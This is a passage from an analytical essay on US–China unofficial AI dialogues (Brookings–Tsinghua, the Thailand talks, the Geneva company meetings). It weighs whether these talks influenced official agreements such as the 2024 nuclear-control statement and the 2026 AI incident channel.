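Members of both delegations have also written together about how military AI could start a crisis. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides such a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. For example, a sensor might mistake a ferry for a warship, a drone might then fire on it and kill passengers, and the other country's navy might retaliate. If that navy also uses AI in its response, that system could fail too.

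Governments can't guard against every accident at once, so Melanie Sisson of Brookings looks for a way to rank them. The usual method is to multiply an accident's likelihood by its severity, but there is no accepted way to estimate the likelihood. Governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee, which would miss the ones they can't, or start with the technologies closest to deployment, which requires predicting how quickly engineers will finish them. Sisson sees no basis for trusting one method over the others.

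Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS, replying to Sisson, would start with the technologies closest to use while watching for newer ones. Sun also warns that the human "in the loop" often has little chance to intervene and merely approves what the machine suggests. Kahl sees a problem with enforcement, because an inspector can't easily tell by looking at a drone whether it runs on AI, and the openness needed to find out could expose military secrets. Kahl therefore suggests confidence-building measures, practical steps that lower the risk of one side misreading the other. For instance, each military would notify the other of exercises involving AI-enabled weapons, and the two governments would promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. That promise would be hard to verify, but notices of exercises are easier to check.

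Xiao's reply is more political. Chinese observers see American export controls as an attempt to contain their country, and Xiao calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". But R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part for Brookings, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. The talks have continued through seven years of poor relations, which supports his view. Limits on weapons would be harder to sustain on mutual interest alone, because a government that secretly broke them might gain a military advantage. Even in the talks, some rounds seemed to make no progress at all, according to Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings.

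The June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues contains five essays by Chinese experts, written as the governments prepared to resume official talks. Sun proposes asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, and extending the principle to other strategic weapons, but thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Qi Haotian of Peking University argues that the principle leaves a gap, because AI will be embedded at many points in the system that informs a leader, and a human who controls the weapons may still act on a machine's mistake.

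The other essays are less about weapons. Xiao worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological misuse, and about governments mistaking a technical failure for a hostile act. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University compares the two countries' routes to artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities). Lu says the US concentrates resources on better models, while China concentrates on spreading AI through its economy. Dong writes about disinformation.

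### The dialogue in Thailand

In the same week as the Geneva talks, another group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand. They also discussed military AI, but in a separate series that took up the subject in about 2018, before the Brookings dialogue existed. The participants included Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*.

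DefenseScoop does not name the organisers of the Thailand meeting, but two documents suggest who they were. Shanahan recalled that in about 2020 the group was drafting definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, convened American, Chinese and other experts for two years to write a code of this kind, the *Code of Conduct for AI-enabled military systems*. By May 2024 the group was finishing standards for testing weapons. That December the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary of 22 testing practices that came out of nearly two years of Track II talks. A group called INHR hosts the full paper. CNAS and INHR are therefore the most likely organisers, although the summary does not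 mention the Thailand meeting.

A former senior American official, speaking anonymously, told DefenseScoop that the Chinese participants had at first wanted to discuss broad principles. The Americans used role-play to show that principles were not enough. One exercise involved two countries called Green-Land and Blue-Land. A weapon belonging to one country hit the other's plane and killed the pilot. An algorithm had caused the killing by accident, but in a tense relationship nobody would believe that. The participants concluded that a country could show it had made a mistake only if it had done a great deal of work on safety and openness before using the weapon.

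The former official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", though DefenseScoop quotes no Chinese participant. Other sessions went less well. In a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested that a weapon could be 75% safe and then asked, possibly as a joke, whether the price was one dead American.

The 22 practices are meant to produce the evidence that was missing in the exercise. Under these practices, militaries should test a weapon in conditions as close as possible to those in which it will be used, and look for new hazards before moving it to a different setting. They should also identify possible catastrophic errors in advance, especially in strategic command systems, and publish parts of their testing methods.

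Investigating an accident is harder, because neither government is likely to let the other's investigators examine its weapons. A fuller, unsigned text of the same practices, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (the initials stand for testing, evaluation, verification and validation), sets out what standards for investigations might cover:

- how serious an incident must be to require an investigation, and whether it should extend beyond the country's own jurisdiction
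- what access investigators would have to secret information
- how the military would fix the fault
- how much it would disclose afterwards

With such standards, the country whose pilot died would know what evidence to expect. But the experts listed the questions without answering them, and asked governments only to "consider" setting standards. The governments' 2026 incident channel also lacks a published threshold.

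### AI companies in Geneva, 2023

Scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian AI company Cohere also met privately with representatives of Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times revealed the two meetings in January 2024, and other outlets repeated its account. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024) reports that the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, arranged the talks.

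The big Chinese developers ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. Google DeepMind received a briefing on the talks but did not attend. The Western companies could therefore discuss AI risks and safety research, but not with the people who would have to change how Chinese companies build their models.

It is unclear how closely governments were involved. Firstpost writes that the meetings had the support of the White House and of British and Chinese officials. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, drawing on the same report, says only that the organisers had briefed them. Both accounts rely on one unnamed negotiator, and it is safer to assume only that officials were briefed.

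### The digital economy dialogue

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit in New York, runs a dialogue with the China-U.S. Green Fund that covers AI among other subjects. Former officials, academics and people from industry met in Beijing for the eighth round in October 2025. They found that the two sides were using "safety" differently. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, while Americans who talk about AI security usually mean weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

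The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) recommends that the two countries make their AI testing methods compatible, which the participants thought more realistic than agreeing on uniform standards. The participants also wanted leading developers and safety experts from both countries to discuss loss of control over AI in a forum protected from changes in US–China relations. They added that neither country should launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres.

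The same document recommends that both governments move from broad restrictions on advanced chips towards permits for uses that do not affect national security. At the Geneva talks, Chinese officials had complained about the chip restrictions, and in this document an American delegation unofficially agreed that they should be narrower.

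## Did the unofficial talks shape the official ones?

Several participants in the unofficial talks think those talks helped bring about the official ones. An unnamed member of the Thailand dialogue made the strongest claim, telling DefenseScoop in May 2024 that without Track II, AI "probably wouldn't have been" one of the seven things Biden and Xi were able to announce at Woodside. The participant reasoned that because AI is so complicated, officials on both sides had to get comfortable with it before recommending it to their leaders.

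Other writers claim less influence for the unofficial talks. Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl wrote for Brookings in April 2024 that the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had worked discreetly, partly "to help lay a path" for the two governments to deal with each other directly, but they didn't say how far this had succeeded. Sun and Liu (2024), in *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI*, wrote that earlier dialogues had laid "an important foundation" for official talks, but those dialogues included discussions at the United Nations and the Group of 20 as well as Track II.

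R. David Edelman makes the most modest and believable claim. He told Hass on a Brookings podcast in July 2026 that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies, so they rely on outsiders to explore where policies might overlap. He said governments keep "total deniability" and can adopt or reject an idea.

Deniability also makes influence hard to prove. An official who borrows an idea from a Track II paper has no reason to say so, and participants may feel they helped even when officials thought of the idea themselves. The claim about Woodside is hard to prove for the same reasons. ChatGPT had made AI a political subject worldwide during the previous year, and both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British AI Safety Summit two weeks before Woodside. Either development could explain why AI was on the agenda, and the participant named no official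 whom Track II had persuaded.

### How could an idea reach an official?

Most of the known contact between the American participants and their government is through former officials. The Thailand participant said these former officials see their old colleagues and "basically debrief over a beer", and hope the Chinese participants do the same. The American team in Thailand also had more formal meetings with Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices before the session, and planned to meet them again afterwards. DefenseScoop does not report what the Pentagon did with the information.

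On the Chinese side, the clearest example is the IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024, where the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". But FAR.AI's own project organised the meeting, and the account doesn't name the officials or mention anything they did next.

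Participants also publish their advice, which anyone in either government can read. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, notes that Chinese experts' published views are not government policy but help shape the debate inside China. Because this advice is public, outsiders can compare it with what the governments later did.

### The advice before Geneva

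Hass and Kahl published their advice on 5 April 2024, less than six weeks before the Geneva talks. They wanted the governments to discuss military AI and how to prevent unintended escalation. They also suggested discussing dangers that threaten both countries, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals and dams, or the release of dangerous pathogens. Finally, they proposed discussing deepfakes, including which channel the governments should use when a fake video made in one country spreads in the other.

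The Chinese advice was more cautious. Sun and Liu had suggested in February that the governments start by comparing terminology, policies, specialist training and views on global governance. In *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, Xiao and Zhu thought consensus might be easier to reach on social questions than on military security.

The talks matched this advice only loosely. Xu and Sun (2024) report in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that the two sides agreed to share their domestic approaches to AI risk, with an emphasis on the safety of advanced systems. This resembles Sun and Liu's earlier proposal. The American complaint about misuse overlaps with Hass and Kahl's worries about cyberattacks and pathogens. But neither government's public account mentions military escalation or deepfakes.

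Export controls, the subject that did the most damage, were on neither list, though Sun and Liu had warned that it would be hard to combine cooperation on regulation with American pressure over hardware. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The delegation also proposed joint research projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

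None of the overlap is specific enough to show influence, since any diplomat preparing a first meeting on AI risk would think of comparing policies and raising misuse. On the July 2026 podcast, Hass called the 2024 talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", which is some evidence against influence, because the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had spent more than four years trying to make that conversation easier. The teams may have helped the meeting happen, but they don't seem to have prepared the officials who attended.

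### Did experts produce the nuclear statement?

The November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is the best case that the unofficial talks influenced the official ones. Hass and Kahl had published the same principle seven months earlier. At an event two months after the statement, a speaker for Brookings was "proud to say" that Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle (Brookings 2025).

The American government did not need persuading, though. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had already promised to seek a global accord that AI must never authorise a nuclear strike without a human involved in the decision (Deccan Herald, *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*). After the Woodside summit, experts predicted that a US–China agreement on AI could include a nuclear pledge (Breaking Defense, *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China*, 2023).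 In October 2024 a White House memorandum prohibited using AI to bypass the existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons (Nover, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, 2024).

The official negotiation also started before the experts published. It took more than a year, according to Sullivan's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), so officials must have been working on the statement by mid-November 2023. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams may have privately agreed on the principle before then, but they have not said when they agreed.

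Beijing's change of mind needs explaining. Sullivan writes that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with Washington would mean departing from Russia's position. On the day of the statement, a reporter pointed out that China had declined only a few months earlier to endorse a declaration in Seoul that kept AI out of nuclear launches. Sullivan (2024), in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, would not explain the change: "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

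Track II could have helped in Beijing, where Fu Ying or Xiao Qian might have told Chinese officials that China would lose nothing by accepting the principle. Or the Chinese team's agreement might have shown American negotiators that Beijing could accept such a sentence, giving them a reason to keep trying. But other explanations don't involve Track II. China may have objected to other parts of the Seoul text, or it may have wanted to end the Biden years on good terms.

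Deciding between these explanations would require knowing when the two teams first agreed, what the Chinese members reported to their government, and what reasons Chinese officials gave each other, none of which is public. The experts deserve credit for publicly identifying, months in advance, something the two governments could agree on, but that doesn't mean they caused the agreement.

### Where did the incident channel come from?

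Influence is even harder to show for the incident channel of September 2026, because so many people had proposed something like it.

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) appeared three weeks after the Geneva talks. Christian Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, modeled the proposal on the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow and a 1971 agreement on communicating about accidents with nuclear weapons. Ruhl suggested that the US and China could also warn each other about major training runs and new AI-enabled weapons. The article quotes the IDAIS statement from Beijing on how dangerous AI could become, so Track II had some influence on Ruhl's case. But the idea was older. The National Security Commission on AI, an official American body, had suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, and CNAS had worked it out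 in more detail with money from Ruhl's fund.

Hass, a Track II participant, also appears to have raised the subject before Geneva. In January 2024 a Brookings article recommended that the official dialogue cover sharing information about AI incidents, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Guest and Williams, analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), credit Hass with co-writing a Brookings "roadmap" for the dialogue, which appears to be the same article. But two months earlier, at Woodside, Xi and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had already seemed convinced that the two countries needed a red phone for AI emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times.

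The idea returned in the spring of 2026, when Mythos alarmed both governments. On 10 May a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication with China about AI. On 13 May *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) called for stronger communication channels for major AI incidents. The next day Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed mechanisms for incident reporting and early warning. Both articles appeared too late to have given the White House the idea, though Xiao and Cai may have suggested it privately before then.

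Xiao (2026) made a more detailed proposal in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* on 3 September, about three weeks before the governments announced the channel. It suggested that the relevant agencies first name emergency contact points for AI and later develop them into a fuller crisis mechanism. American experts were making similar proposals. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends regular meetings with a narrow scope, drawing on an existing agreement under which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary line for technical information about shared risks, which the two sides would use routinely to keep it working.

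Each government published only one sentence about the channel, which is too little to match it to any of these proposals. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating the channel in the meetings before the summit. In November, Bessent said that Trump had directed the dialogue (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). He was speaking at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs its own Track II dialogue. This shows that Track II participants and the officials in charge attend some of the same events, but not that anyone at the Treasury got the idea from Track II. Mythos is a better explanation for the timing than any article.

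The channel's rules might provide better evidence, if the governments ever publish them. The rules would suggest influence if they contained an unusual detail that first appeared in a Track II paper, such as one of the Thailand group's proposals on how to investigate an accident. Confirming that influence would still require negotiators' drafts or testimony, because officials can arrive at the same solution themselves.

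The details matter because China has ignored such lines before. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US Secretary of Defense tried to call his counterpart on an existing crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*. The advice to make routine use of the new channel addresses that problem, and outside experts could still be useful on practical points like this.

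### Objections to the unofficial talks

Hass reports hearing scepticism about Track II both inside and outside government. An obvious complaint is that participants cannot bind their governments. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, wants the talks on an official track because he thinks a "green light from the top in China" matters, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Sullivan calls Track II valuable but sees no substitute for governments talking directly. Edelman has likewise said that Track II can never claim more access than official talks. The complaint is fair, but it counts against Track II only if someone proposes unofficial talks as a replacement for diplomacy.

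Another worry is that the Chinese participants may be speaking for their government. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expected people from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties on average than the Americans. Their example was the Beijing Academy of AI, which later co-hosted the second IDAIS meeting. The academy receives money from the central government and the city of Beijing, and was building some of China's most advanced models. Guest and colleagues thought these ties might limit what Chinese participants can say and change how others should interpret it, but they didn't want to exclude anyone. (Heide later co-founded the Safe AI Forum.) Soviet scientists had also been closer to their government than the Americans were at the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings on nuclear weapons.

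Outsiders learn less about what independent Chinese experts think from an agreement with people close to the Chinese state. But if the purpose is to get ideas to officials, well-connected participants are the right people to invite. The American team in Thailand, with its Pentagon meetings, also had close ties to its government.

The former American official in the Thailand dialogue assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, and didn't mind: "We actually want to impart information." The official added that a report through Chinese intelligence would get there faster. This is a good answer for anything the Americans mean to say, but less reassuring about what retired generals and company scientists might let slip.

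*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) warns that participants might explain how to build more dangerous systems, or reveal how capable their country's systems already are. Participants could do the first even in a conversation about safety. For example, developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to behave better, and the same training makes the model more useful. An expert who explained such a technique in detail could help a rival build a better product or weapon. Revealing capabilities is also dangerous, because a country that learns its rival's infrastructure depends on fragile AI knows what to attack.

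Guest and Williams recommend choosing subjects carefully. They consider it safe for participants to compare regulations, discuss red lines, share lessons about outside audits, and even share some technical work, such as methods for detecting that a system is behaving abnormally. This seems sensible, although it rules out some of the safety techniques most worth sharing. They also deliberately left out the risk that attending a meeting exposes participants to espionage, so their list does not address the former official's point about a spy in the room.

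Critics can also say that signatories gave up little by signing the joint statements. Most of the scientists who asked AI companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety did not control such a budget, though Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, did. Guest and colleagues partly answer this criticism by arguing that a published statement lets people in each country know that experts in the other are worried too, which may stop each side from neglecting safety because it assumes the other will. Signing also carries some risk. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may accuse participants of helping an adversary, and that officials may resent what looks like unauthorised foreign policy.

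Still, agreement among experts is a poor guide to what governments will accept. Sullivan's negotiators needed more than a year to get agreement on one sentence about nuclear weapons that almost no reasonable person would dispute.

### Which subjects suit unofficial talks?

Some analysts think experts in the unofficial talks should keep handling the military and technical details. A month after Geneva, China-US Focus predicted that the most productive talks on military AI would still happen in Track II, where participants can work on practice instead of principles, and it considered simulated crises especially valuable. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends bringing more scientists and technical experts into Track II and Track 1.5 talks, but it also suggests an official dialogue on military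 AI.

Guest and colleagues gave organisers nearly the opposite advice, suggesting that they avoid military subjects because people tend to see national security as zero-sum. But they were writing about meetings of scientists, like those of IDAIS, on AI that escapes human control. Retired officers whose work already concerns war may have less to lose by discussing it.

Leaving technical subjects to unofficial talks has a drawback. MacCarthy and Schonander want official delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts, partly because of what happened in Geneva. Xiao calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have much of the knowledge about advanced AI but governments have the power to act on it. Xiao wants more systematic channels between the two, which occasional informal debriefings do not provide.

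Chinese participants make fairly modest claims about the unofficial talks. Xiao wrote in May 2026 that the exchanges "may not attract headlines" but help reduce misunderstanding, and that many experts on both sides share similar concerns whatever their politics. In January 2025, when no official talks were under way, Xiao told China Daily that dialogue was important even though the government might not be ready to discuss the subject directly. Sun and Liu called such exchanges a useful supplement to official talks. Chinese scholars may be modest because they would gain little by announcing that they had influenced their foreign ministry.

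By September 2026 Xiao thought experts were already discussing many of the technical questions, and that the main obstacles were political. But Xiao also wrote that Chinese and American researchers had fewer and fewer chances to meet, and asked for safe venues, online or in third countries, where they could talk without worrying that doing so would make future travel harder.
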